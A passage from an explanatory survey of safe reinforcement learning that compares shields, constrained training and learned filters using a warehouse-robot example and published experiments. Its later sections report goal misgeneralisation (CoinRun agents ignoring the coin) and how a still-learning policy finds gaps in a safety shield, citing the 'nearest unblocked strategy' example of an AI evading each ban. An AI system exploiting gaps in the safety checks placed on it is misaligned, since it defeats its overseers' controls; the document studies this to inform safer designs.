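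They collected data at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policies at budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The table gives the average amount by which the cost exceeded the budget. The last two columns each cover two algorithms.

| Simulated task | Constraint-conditioned policy | Lagrangian methods with the budget as an input | Mixing two policies with fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, driving in a circle | 0.6 | 5.3 and 2.8 | 3.1 and 4.5 |
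| Car, driving in a circle | 1.6 | 12.2 and 14.5 | 9.1 and 7.8 |
| Drone, flying in a circle | 0.3 | 13.2 and 19.6 | 0.5 and 6.6 |
| Drone, flying fast between boundaries | 0.2 | 8.7 and 11.3 | 9.5 and 48.0 |
| Four-legged robot, running between boundaries | 3.1 | 8.5 and 23.7 | 5.2 and 0.2 |

The constraint-conditioned policy kept closest to the budget in four of the five tasks, but still exceeded it in some tests. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess that tightens with more training budgets. The bound holds with a stated confidence, but only within the chosen range of budgets and only if the values split into the two kinds of features.

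The mixing methods in this comparison blended two policies at every step. An engineer could instead pick one of the two at random at the start of each run. If one policy has an expected cost of 20 and the other 60, choosing each with equal probability gives an expected cost of exactly 40, whatever the task. Each run would still follow either the cautious policy or the riskier one.

The cost function stays the same throughout, so a change in what counts as a violation, such as a different forbidden area, requires new training.

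### Reusing stored policies under a new cost

The warehouse robot could not adopt the new rule at first because its training had never estimated how often each action leads into the loading area. *Successor features* provide such estimates for events chosen in advance. For each stored policy and action, they give the expected discounted number of times each event will follow. If the events include entering each of 12 areas, closing area 7 changes only the weight on one event. Multiplying each expected count by its weight and adding the results then gives the new action values.

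*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to constrained MDPs. The agent uses a multiplier to combine each action's expected reward and cost, and takes the action with the best combined value under any stored policy. The algorithm finds the multiplier by the same alternation as Lagrangian training, but for each multiplier value it picks the best stored policy instead of training one. At the junction, with one stored policy for each route, this requires only the returns and costs already recorded, and no further deliveries.

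The method works only if the new reward and cost are weighted sums of the listed events, the environment responds to actions as before, and the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. Banning an event not on the list requires new training. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in combined value. The loss is small if a stored task resembles the new one and the multiplier is accurate, but the bound does not limit the number of violations.

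Feng and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four rooms, on a simulated two-jointed arm and in a Safety Gym navigation task. It generally caused fewer failures than other transfer methods, and in the grid world, estimating the multiplier led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The agent still trained on every new task for 20,000 to 200,000 steps, and some of its random exploration ended in failures. When the researchers switched off exploration halfway through the 128 grid-world tasks, violations almost stopped.

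These experiments changed the goals or rewards between tasks but kept the unsafe places the same. So they are more direct evidence for reusing a safety rule on a new task than for adding a new rule to an old task.

### Choosing the forbidden outcome with an image

Some outcomes are difficult to describe with coordinates or events. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify such an outcome with a picture. For example, a robot arm that sweeps clutter from a table may have to keep objects out of one corner today and collect them there tomorrow.

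AnySafe relies on a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how actions change it. A second network estimates the reachability value from the latent state and an encoded image of the forbidden outcome. During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a random image from the world model's data, treats it as forbidden and learns to avoid it inside the model's predictions. When the system is in use, AnySafe works like the standard reachability filter but requires the predicted value to stay above an adjustable threshold instead of zero.

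The threshold determines how similar a situation must be to the picture to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues set it using pairs of images that a person has labelled as showing the same failure. With 99 such pairs and a target of 90 per cent, the method ranks the pairs from most to least similar and takes the 90th score as the threshold. A new pair of the same kind then has at least a 90 per cent chance of counting as a match. The user can recalibrate the threshold to make the filter more or less cautious without retraining.

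This guarantee covers only recognizing failures. The filter also applies the same threshold to its learned values, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that their errors are small. In tests with a simulated car and a physical robot arm, AnySafe performed about as well as filters trained for a single forbidden outcome. It is suited to outcomes that resemble its training images, but an outcome unlike any of them requires more data and training. So does a rule about order or duration, because a single image cannot represent it.

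### Which changes each method can handle

The last column of the table applies only if a broken actuator makes some actions impossible. An actuator that only becomes weaker, such as a worn brake, changes the effects of the remaining actions, so every shield would also need a new model.

| Method | New threshold | New forbidden region | New kind of rule | Lost actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shield | Has no threshold | Continue the computation to add a ban, restart it to lift one | Add a safety automaton and recompute | Delete the lost actions and continue the computation |
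| Probabilistic shield | Compare the stored risks with the new limit | Recompute the risks | Add a safety automaton and recompute | Recompute the risks |
| Dynamic shield | Has no threshold | Combine stored shields, after computing one more if the region is not in the family | Recompute with a larger model | Delete the lost actions and remove dead ends |
| STARs | No risk threshold, but $\gamma$ is adjustable at run time | Merge in a new template | Merge in a new template, including for liveness | Mark the lost actions as unsafe |
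| Fine-tuning under a budget | Train again | Train again | Train again | Train again |
| Budget as an input | Change the input, within the trained range | Train again | Train again | Train again |
| Successor features | Re-estimate the multiplier | Change the weights if the features cover the region | Train again unless the features cover it | Train again |
| AnySafe | Recalibrate | Supply a new image similar to the training data | Train again | Train again |

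## What remains of the guarantee when the model is wrong, incomplete or learned

A worst-case shield guarantees that the agent will obey the safety rule, whatever the policy does, if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do, the shield reads the current state correctly, and the agent starts in the winning region. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may still behave safely, but the proof no longer applies.

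### Wrong probabilities

Suppose the warehouse's traffic data came from a quiet month, and the wide route's true risk is 0.08 per delivery instead of 0.02. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.05 still allows the wide route, because it uses the stored figure. The chance that a robot on this route enters the loading area at least once in 50 deliveries is then 0.98 instead of 0.64. Constrained training has the same weakness if its simulator uses the old figure. The best policy for a budget of 0.05 took the short route on three deliveries in eight and the wide route on the rest, so its true risk would be 0.0875 per delivery.

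Small errors also add up over a mission. If the model's probabilities for each step are wrong by at most $\eta$ in total, the predicted chance of a violation within $h$ steps can be wrong by up to $h\eta$. To predict the risk of 50 deliveries to within 0.05, the engineer would need to know the probabilities for each delivery to within 0.001.

A worst-case shield does not have this problem, because it uses only the list of possible outcomes. It blocks the wide route whether the risk is 0.02 or 0.08. But it fails if the list omits an outcome. If a parked forklift forces the robot off the long route and into the loading area once in 1,000 deliveries, the "absolute" guarantee is false, and the chance of at least one entry in 50 deliveries is about 0.05.

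### Ranges of probabilities from recorded data

An engineer who must estimate the probabilities can give the shield a range for each instead of a single figure. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes such ranges from recorded transitions with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. The ranges for the wide route might change as follows, where the last column assumes a threshold of 0.05 per decision.

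| Recorded trips | Entries | 95% range for the risk | Does the shield allow the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 to 0.31 | No |
| 100 | 2 | 0.002 to 0.070 | No |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.012 to 0.031 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.017 to 0.023 | Yes |

The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges. Its backward computation resembles that of an ordinary probabilistic shield, with an added maximum:

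$$x(s) = \min_a \; \max_{P \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\, x(s')$$

Here $x(s)$ is the risk from state $s$ and equals 1 if $s$ is bad, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the ranges. The shield is restrictive when there is little data and allows more actions as the ranges narrow.

The resulting guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) and has two probabilities. The risk limit applies to each run of the robot, and the confidence applies to the data. At a confidence of 0.95, up to one data collection in 20 may produce a range that misses the true value, and a shield built from those data has no guarantee.

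All the ranges have to be right at once, so each one needs a much higher confidence than 0.95. In a model with 3,000 possible transitions, each range can have at most a 0.05/3,000 chance of being wrong, or one in 60,000. For 20 entries in 1,000 trips, this raises the upper end of the range from 0.031 to about 0.046, just under the threshold.

Data alone can never show that an outcome is impossible. A thousand trips by the long route without an entry are consistent with a risk of one in a million. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need to assume either that the engineer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, about 370 trips that all end at the next junction rule out any other outcome for that route at 95 per cent confidence. The forklift's probability of one in 1,000 is below this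 minimum, so the shield would wrongly treat the long route as free of risk.

This shield also limits the total risk of a run, unlike shields with a separate threshold for each decision. It keeps a *violation budget*, which starts at the risk limit. With each action, the agent must also divide the remaining budget among the states it might reach next, and the worst-case expected budget after the step must not exceed the budget before it. In the earlier example with two rooms and a coin toss, the agent would have to commit the budget to one room before the toss. This gives the shield information it lacked in that example about how much risk the agent plans to take in the other room. A policy trained without the shield does not supply this information, so an engineer would need to add a rule for dividing the budget.

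The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, then trained agents with the shield in place. With enough samples, the shields met the required level of safety, and rewards approached those obtained with a shield built from the true probabilities. With too few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required level. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed that level at small and moderate sample sizes.

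These tests can only roughly confirm the theory, because each result averages three training runs with 15 test episodes each. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the risk is below about 6 per cent. The guarantee applies to the environment that supplied the samples, which here was a simulator that can start in any state. Collecting them in the warehouse would take 1,000 trips by the short route, with about 100 entries into the loading area. Position logs from before the ban could supply the samples without new entries, provided that traffic has not changed since.

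### When the robot does not know its state

Sensors often reveal only part of the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding observations, and the agent has to infer from its history which states it could be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies shields to such agents.

A robot might not know which of two identical-looking junctions it is at. At the first, turning right leads into the loading area and turning left is safe. At the second, the reverse is true. Each junction has a safe action, so both belong to the winning region of a robot that knows its position. But if the robot could be at either junction, neither turn is certain to be safe. The shield must therefore keep the robot from approaching these junctions until it knows where it is.

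The backward computation can handle this by working on sets of possible states. A set is dangerous if every action either is unsafe for some member or can lead to a dangerous set. But 20 states already form about a million sets. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) looks for a large winning region, not necessarily the largest, which is enough for safety. It also notes that the region does not depend on the transition probabilities. Wrong probabilities alone therefore cannot break this kind of shield, although a missing transition or observation can.

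Such a model treats the observations as correct but incomplete, but a neural network that estimates position from a camera image can be wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles this with *conformal prediction*, the kind of calibration that AnySafe uses for its similarity threshold. The method uses labelled examples to measure how wrong the network tends to be, then outputs a set of possible states instead of one. For each observation, the set contains the true state with a probability that the user chooses. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. The paper illustrates the method with an experimental system that guides aeroplanes along taxiways.

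The chosen probability applies to each observation separately. At 95 per cent, and with independent errors, the chance that 50 sets in a row all contain the true state is only about 8 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a probability of about 99.9 per cent for each set, which makes the sets larger and the shield stricter. When a set misses the true state, the guarantee does not hold for that step, although a violation does not always follow. The paper bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state only for agents with perfect perception. Calibration also assumes that the camera's future images resemble the labelled ones, which may no longer be true when the lighting in the warehouse changes.

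### Noticing that the environment has changed

A model that was correct at first can become wrong when a floor gets wet or a tyre wears down. A monitor can compare each transition with the model while the robot runs. For a worst-case shield, a single transition that contradicts the model, such as the burst pipe in the hot-water example, is enough to show that the model is wrong.

When a model gives probabilities, a single event cannot prove it wrong. Seven or more entries in 100 trips would happen about 0.4 per cent of the time if the wide route's risk is 0.02, and about 70 per cent of the time if it is 0.08. An alarm set to go off at the seventh entry would therefore rarely be false, but it would miss the error in about 30 per cent of 100-trip batches, and it would go off only after seven violations. A monitor also detects changes only in the quantities that the model tracks.

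After an alarm, the shield must work with a model that is no longer reliable. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) widens the forbidden area by the size of the prediction error. In its simulation, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid with 16 holes. Each action normally moves the robot one square, but in a slippery phase it slides one square further. A small neural network predicts each movement, and the shield blocks any action whose predicted result is a hole.

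When the slippery phase begins, the network still predicts that a robot two squares from a hole can step towards it and stop one square short, so the robot may take that step and slide in. If the first slide happens somewhere harmless, the shield measures a prediction error of one square and also forbids every square within one square of a hole. The network makes the same wrong prediction for the next step towards a hole from two squares away, but the shield now blocks that step. Meanwhile, the system collects 1,000 new samples and retrains the network. It restores the original limits once the predictions have been right for 800 steps.

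| Method | Average rate of unsafe states |
|---|---|
| No shield | 0.77% |
| Shield | 0.016% |
| Shield with Fear Field | 0.0018% |

In 60 per cent of the 50 trials, the robot with Fear Field never reached an unsafe state. The remaining failures came from inaccurate retraining. In two trials, the robot got stuck in a cycle after the floor returned to normal, because its repeated failures did not produce the data needed to correct the model. The robot also took longer to find a new route after each change, and the method can't protect it from the first unexpected outcome. The test world was small and deterministic, so every prediction error meant a real change. On a floor where wheels sometimes slip anyway, the method would need to separate ordinary noise from a new condition.

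Later shields estimate what has changed. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) describe a shield that infers hidden properties, such as friction, from recent movements. It then predicts how dangerous each action would be under those properties and adds a margin for uncertainty, again using conformal prediction. They prove a link between prediction errors and bounds on the average rate of cost. In simulated robot tasks, the method balanced safety and return better than the alternatives, including under conditions absent from training.

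A policy that learned to meet a cost budget faces the same changes without a shield. Han and Feng (2026) measured the effect in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, using a simulated robot that moves to goals among hazards with a cost budget of 10. They trained policies in five ways and tested them in 64 new simulated environments.

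| Training method | Cost in training | Cost in new environments | Reward in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions only | 9.7 | 29.6 | 91 |
| Randomised conditions | 9.6 | 35.9 | 83 |
| Deliberately disturbed observations | 9.8 | 24.1 | 13 |
| Pessimistic estimate of safety | 10.0 | 11.2 | 43 |
| Han and Feng's adaptive policy | 9.5 | 8.9 | 50 |

Every policy met its cost budget in training, but only the adaptive one still met it afterwards. Varying the training conditions alone led to a higher average cost than standard training. In a second task, a self-driving car with a budget of 20, the cost of the policy with standard training rose from 19.3 to 31.0, while the adaptive policy's cost was 16.8.

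The adaptive policy estimates a short numerical description of its environment from the transitions it observes. At first it judges actions by the worst part of their predicted range of costs, and it becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. Without this early caution, Han and Feng prove the bound

$$J_C \le d + L\,\varepsilon(N)$$

where $\varepsilon(N)$ is the average error of the description after $N$ observed transitions and $L$ measures how strongly that error affects the cost. The initial caution has to lower the cost by at least $L\,\varepsilon(N)$ for the policy to stay within the budget $d$. The engineer estimates both quantities in simulation, and the theory assumes that the real environment lies within the range of conditions used in training. It also assumes that the environment stays fixed after deployment, so a sudden patch of ice is outside its scope. All the "new environments"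 in the tests were simulated too.

### Looking ahead in a learned world model

For some tasks, nobody has a usable model. The Atari shield described earlier copied the game's emulator and tried out moves in the copy. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with a world model learned from experience. The designers still have to label which states break the rule.

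Before each move, the shield uses the world model to generate 512 possible futures under the agent's current policy, each 15 steps long. If fewer than 99 per cent of these futures look safe, meaning that six or more look unsafe, a separate backup policy trained only to avoid costs takes over.

A look-ahead of 15 steps may be too short. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that steps onto a conveyor belt leading to a pool of acid. If the belt is longer than the look-ahead, the shield detects the danger only when the robot can no longer get off. They therefore train two *safety critics* to estimate the cost that would follow the end of each simulated future. This extends the effective horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play, without simulating every step.

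The proof covers only the error from using a limited number of futures. To estimate the probability of a safe future to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being further off, it is enough to sample

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. About 740 give an estimate within 0.05 of the truth 95 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the futures come from the real game's dynamics. If the world model has never seen the gun overheat, a million imagined futures will show the same cool gun. Goodall and Belardinelli leave a bound that includes the model's error for future work.

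They trained agents on two games with rules that Giacobbe and colleagues had defined, and counted violations over the whole of training.

| Game | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield | Best score without the shield | Best score with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| *Seaquest* | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield prevented about a quarter of the violations in *Assault* and more than two thirds in *Seaquest*. Each figure comes from a single training run, shorter than is usual for these games, and Goodall and Belardinelli call the results preliminary. The earlier shield, which used the exact emulator, completely prevented trained agents from overheating the gun. The results are not directly comparable, because the new count also includes laser hits and mistakes from early training, when the world model was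 still poor. Still, thousands of violations remained with the new shield, so it reduces risk but does not guarantee any limit on it.

AnySafe and other filters that work on a compressed camera image depend on a learned model in the same way. Such a model can predict a harmless outcome with high confidence for a situation unlike any in its training data. One precaution is to train several copies of the model and forbid any situation where their predictions strongly disagree. The filter then keeps the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. This precaution fails if all the copies learned the same mistake from the same data.

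### A learned critic as the filter

A filter need not predict the future step by step if it has a critic that estimates the cost of each action directly. Fine-tuning under a cost budget produces such a critic as a by-product, and an engineer could keep it and use it to block every action whose estimated cost exceeds a threshold.

The errors of such a critic do not cancel out. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 0.08 and the threshold is 0.05. An accurate critic would block all ten, but one with random errors lets through the ones whose cost it underestimates by at least 0.03, and the policy then chooses among them. The critic is also least reliable in states that were rare in training, and the filter may push the robot into such states.

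*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents an algorithm, ProSh, that limits the damage from a wrong critic. ProSh gives the agent a *risk budget*, the expected cost it may still incur. A *backup critic* estimates the cost that would follow each action if the agent then behaved as safely as possible. If the policy's choices would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the safest action just often enough to bring the expected cost back to the limit.

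For the warehouse robot with a budget of 0.05 for one delivery, the trained policy's expected cost is 0.083 and the long route's is 0. The shield sends the robot by the long route with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{0.083 - 0.05}{0.083 - 0} \approx 0.40$$

and otherwise lets the policy choose. The robot then takes the short route 48 per cent of the time, the wide route 9 per cent and the long route 43 per cent. Its expected return is 7.68, compared with 8.75 for the best policy within the same budget. A mask at a threshold of 0.05 gave a lower return, 7.25, but a much smaller risk, because it never let the robot take the short route.

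With a starting budget $d$, ProSh's expected total cost is at most

$$d + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the backup critic's largest error in any state and for any action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for cost. This requires a starting budget large enough to cover the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the extra cost is at most 2. With an error of 0.1, it is at most 20, which is twice the budget of 10 in most of the paper's experiments.

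The guarantee thus depends on the accuracy of the critic instead of the accuracy of a model, and the critic's accuracy is hard to check. An engineer can measure the critic's average error on recorded data, but $\Delta$ is its worst error anywhere, including where no data exist. The paper lists settings in which the error should shrink to zero in the long run, such as a small table of values with enough exploration, but this does not establish how accurate the critic is when it is deployed. The bound is also on the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed it. ProSh can provably come close to the best possible return only in deterministic environments.

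The tests covered six simulated robot tasks with three training runs each. ProSh stayed within the budget throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in two that involve driving in a circle. In the two hardest tasks, a robot has to reach goals among hazards with a budget of 5. ProSh's average cost stayed below that budget, but the spread between runs extended above it. Lagrangian methods far exceeded the budget in those two tasks, while a version of Sauté stayed safe in both but earned almost no reward.

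ProSh trained all these agents and their critics together from scratch. To attach the shield to a finished policy, an engineer would first have to train the backup critic and its safe policy on other data. The finished policy also does not specify a risk budget for each action, but the shield could instead use the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost, as in the warehouse calculation.

### Why not use the model to plan?

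If an engineer can use a model to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, it may be simpler to compute the whole policy from that model and do without the neural network. This is true at the warehouse junction, where the table of three routes contains both the returns and the risks, and working out the best mix took one line of arithmetic. It is also a reasonable objection to shields that use a complete simulator, such as the emulator in the Atari experiments, since a planner could search the same simulator for points as well as dangers.

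Most shields use far less information. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replies that engineers can compute a shield even where they could not compute the best policy, because the shield's model can leave out whatever does not affect safety. The *Seaquest* shield's model, for example, includes depth, oxygen and divers but not sharks or missiles, so it could not be used to plan for a high score.

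Shielding and planning also need different kinds of accuracy from a model. The hot-water tank's shield needs only limits on the outflow. A planner meant to save heating energy needs a model of when people actually draw hot water, because a policy planned for the worst possible demand would waste energy. A shield's model can be imprecise as long as it includes everything that could happen, and the imprecision only causes some unnecessary interventions.

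This advantage shrinks when safety depends on most of the environment. To avoid people, a robot in a crowd needs to predict how they move, and those predictions cover much of what it needs to navigate.

A shield can also help an agent that already has a model for planning. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds shields to a planner that chooses actions while it runs. Such a planner has time to sample only some of the possible futures, so it can miss a rare disaster. The shield's winning region, computed in advance, accounts for every possibility in the model. But if the planner and the shield share one model, neither accounts for outcomes that the model omits.

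## When the policy pursues the wrong goal

A shield can work perfectly, with a correct model and reliable sensors, while the policy it constrains pursues the wrong goal. Suppose every parcel in the delivery robot's training was for the last of four bays in an aisle. Driving to the end of the aisle then earned the same reward as driving to the bay on the parcel's label. If the warehouse later uses all four bays, a robot that learned to drive to the end of the aisle will still steer and dock well, but it will take every parcel to the last bay.

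Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were maximising a different reward. "Goal" here describes only the policy's behaviour, not what goes on inside the network. This failure can happen even when the reward function is correct. In the warehouse, the policy was rewarded for correct deliveries, but the correct bay was always the last one during training.

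### Wrong goals and lost skills

A robot that has lost its skills in a new building gets stuck or wanders about. A robot with the wrong goal moves purposefully to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues turn this difference into a test by comparing two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

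The agent explanation takes the probability that something pursuing a goal $R$ would follow this path, and averages it over possible goals. The device explanation does the same for simple rules $d$ that react to the surroundings without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the reward is low but the agent explanation fits better on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal.

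They tested the definition on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths to the goal's former location had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, the same as paths to the true goal. Paths that imitated a loss of skill, by moving at random until they met a memorised route, had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as the environment grows, so the definition is more useful for clarifying the concept than for testing a real robot.

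### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen image as input. The coin was at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level, but at a random reachable place in the test levels.

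The trained agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way. The coin still had some effect on their behavior, since they missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. Ignoring the coin in those levels lowers the average reward per level by at most 0.2 points out of 10, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents learned.

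Further tests examined what the agents had learned instead. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but the agent continued through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall rather than the coin.

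The same failure appeared in other games. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In another maze game, agents were rewarded for opening chests while keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect useless ones.

### Harms that the rule names

If the warehouse closes the end of the aisle, so that the robot's wrong goal now lies in a forbidden area, a worst-case shield keeps the robot out. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues depends on the rule, the abstraction and the starting state, but not on the policy's goal, so it covers a well-trained policy, a random one and one that heads for the forbidden area whenever it can. Even a controller trained to make the hot-water tank overflow could not do so, because the shield would block it from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

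This is the approach's greatest strength, and constrained training has no equivalent. A cost budget constrains a policy's average behaviour only in its training environment, and a policy with a misgeneralised goal behaves differently elsewhere.

Probabilistic shields with a limit on each decision offer less protection. If a policy's wrong goal leads it to take an action with the full permitted risk of 0.05 on every delivery, the chance of a violation in 50 deliveries rises from the wide route's 0.64 to

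$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The limit on each decision holds whatever the goal, but the total risk still depends on what the policy prefers.

### Harms that the rule leaves out

If the last bay is next to a fire exit, the robot may park in front of the exit while it waits to unload. A shield against entering the loading area would not prevent this, because it checks only the outcomes in its rule. With a correct goal, the robot could still block the exit, but it would go there on only a quarter of its deliveries.

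Enforcing one rule can also make another harm more common. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that keeps a simulated car away from obstacles but does not cover kerbs. Cars trained with the filter hit the kerb more often, in both training and testing, than cars trained without it.

### Failing at the task

The robot that takes every parcel to the last bay may never break a safety rule. If the parcels are split equally among four bays, it delivers only 25 per cent of them correctly but can still have a perfect safety record, with no violations and no interventions by the shield.

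The engineer could add the rule "never release a parcel at a bay that does not match its label". A shield can enforce this rule because it is a safety property. The robot would then drive to the last bay as before and stand there with three parcels out of four. This is an improvement, since a stationary robot is easier to notice than a misdelivered parcel, but the parcels still do not arrive.

A shield for liveness could push the robot towards the right bay, but the engineer would first have to model the bays, the labels and the rule for matching them. An ordinary program could use that same information to choose the destination and leave only the driving to the network, so the learned goal would no longer affect that choice.

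A safety shield may even help a policy pursue the wrong goal. A shield that protected the CoinRun agent from enemies and obstacles would probably help it reach the end of more levels, passing more coins on the way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar concern from Ngo and colleagues that making a system's skills more robust could worsen outcomes if the system uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

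No published experiment appears to have added a shield to a policy known to have misgeneralised its goal, so these predictions rest on how shields work. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports the closest test. It added a learned safety filter to a deliberately poor robot policy, trained to imitate demonstrations that could lead to unsafe outcomes. The filter reduced violations by 63.6 per cent and did not needlessly override a good policy. The filter had learned to recognise the poor policy's failures, so the test supports the claim about named harms but provides no evidence about the others.

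### When the wrong goal lies behind the boundary

If the robot's wrong goal lies inside a forbidden area, the robot keeps proposing forbidden actions, and the shield may wrongly approve any of them. If sensor errors make the shield approve one in 1,000 forbidden actions, a policy that proposes 10 of them over 1,000 deliveries gets 0.01 approved on average, while a policy that proposes 800 gets 0.8 approved.

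A robot that waits at the boundary can encounter a shield error much sooner than one that rarely goes there. If the shield stops the robot and checks a new request ten times per second, and each check has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly allowing the request, the robot crosses the boundary after 100 seconds on average. An engineer who measured the shield's error rate with a policy that rarely approached the boundary would badly underestimate this risk.

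When a shield replaces an action, the replacement can also serve the wrong goal. With projection, a robot heading into a closed area ends up driving along its edge. If the shield instead uses the policy's next choice, it follows a ranking learned for the wrong goal and will probably select another way to the same place. A fixed fallback such as stopping avoids this but risks deadlock.

A frozen policy's network gives the same output for the same input, however often the shield intervenes, so the policy does not search for gaps in the rule. It can still reach a gap if its usual route or the shield's corrections lead there.

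### Policies that keep learning

A policy that continues to train under the old reward tends to find gaps in the shield, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward. Suppose the shield's label uses only the robot's centre point, and the robot earns 9 points per delivery by cutting along the edge of the loading area with part of its body inside, compared with 8 for the wide route. A policy that is still learning will eventually find this shortcut if it explores enough, whereas a frozen policy has no particular tendency to take it.

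Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The Arbital page of that name describes an imagined AI system that maximises human happiness and plans to give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine, and each further ban leads to a slightly different plan. A plan that resembles a banned one will probably score highly for the same reason the banned one did.

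*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* applies the argument to patches of the form "maximise the reward subject to these constraints". A constrained MDP has the same form. A policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian can exploit the centre-point label in the same way, because the cost signal does not record an entry when the robot cuts the corner.

Arbital lists three conditions under which the problem should recur:

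- The system searches for actions that serve its goal.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar alternatives.
- The designers cannot specify exactly what they value in that domain.

If the centre square is banned in tic-tac-toe, no equivalent move goes unnoticed, because a person can examine every square. A small warehouse with a fixed floor plan and a few routes is closer to tic-tac-toe than to the happiness example. A robot arm that handles arbitrary objects is much further from tic-tac-toe.

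Engineers build warehouse robots that maximise one thing and use ad hoc penalties to exclude bad solutions. This works well when the reward is nearly right and the rule covers a well-defined place. A reply in the page's comments says reasonable developers would never build such a system because the design is obviously unworkable, which may be true when the goal is human happiness. The page's argument gives a reason to expect that a policy learning under a new ban will find substitutes for the banned behaviour, but it does not show how often this happens. Its only observed examples are people who comply with the letter of a law and evade its purpose.

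### Depending on the shield

Continued training under a shield can also leave unsafe choices in the policy. When a post-shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm still needs a reward for the action the policy originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider assigning either the replacement's reward or a penalty. With the replacement's reward, unsafe choices may well be part of an optimal policy, because they have no bad consequences. With a penalty, the policy can learn to avoid unsafe choices but isn't guaranteed to, so the shield has to stay in place in both cases.

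Suppose that at the warehouse junction the shield replaces the short route with the wide one, and the algorithm credits the result to the short route. Both routes then appear to be worth 8 points. A policy that picks the short route 80 per cent of the time and the wide route otherwise earns as much as any other, so training does not favour either route. Without the shield, that policy would enter the loading area on 8.4 per cent of its deliveries, slightly more often than before the extra training.

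In two further set-ups of the *Snake* experiments described earlier, Könighofer and colleagues penalised the agent 100 points for every action the shield blocked. All agents tested with a shield used a threshold of 0.01.

| Training | Games won out of 1,000 without a shield | Games won out of 1,000 with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield without penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties (threshold 0.01) | 776 | 919 |
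| Permissive shield with penalties (threshold 0.5) | 741 | 925 |

Penalties reduced the dependence but did not remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that learning was harder for the agents because the penalty applied to actions that might lead to a collision some steps later, rather than to the action that immediately caused one.

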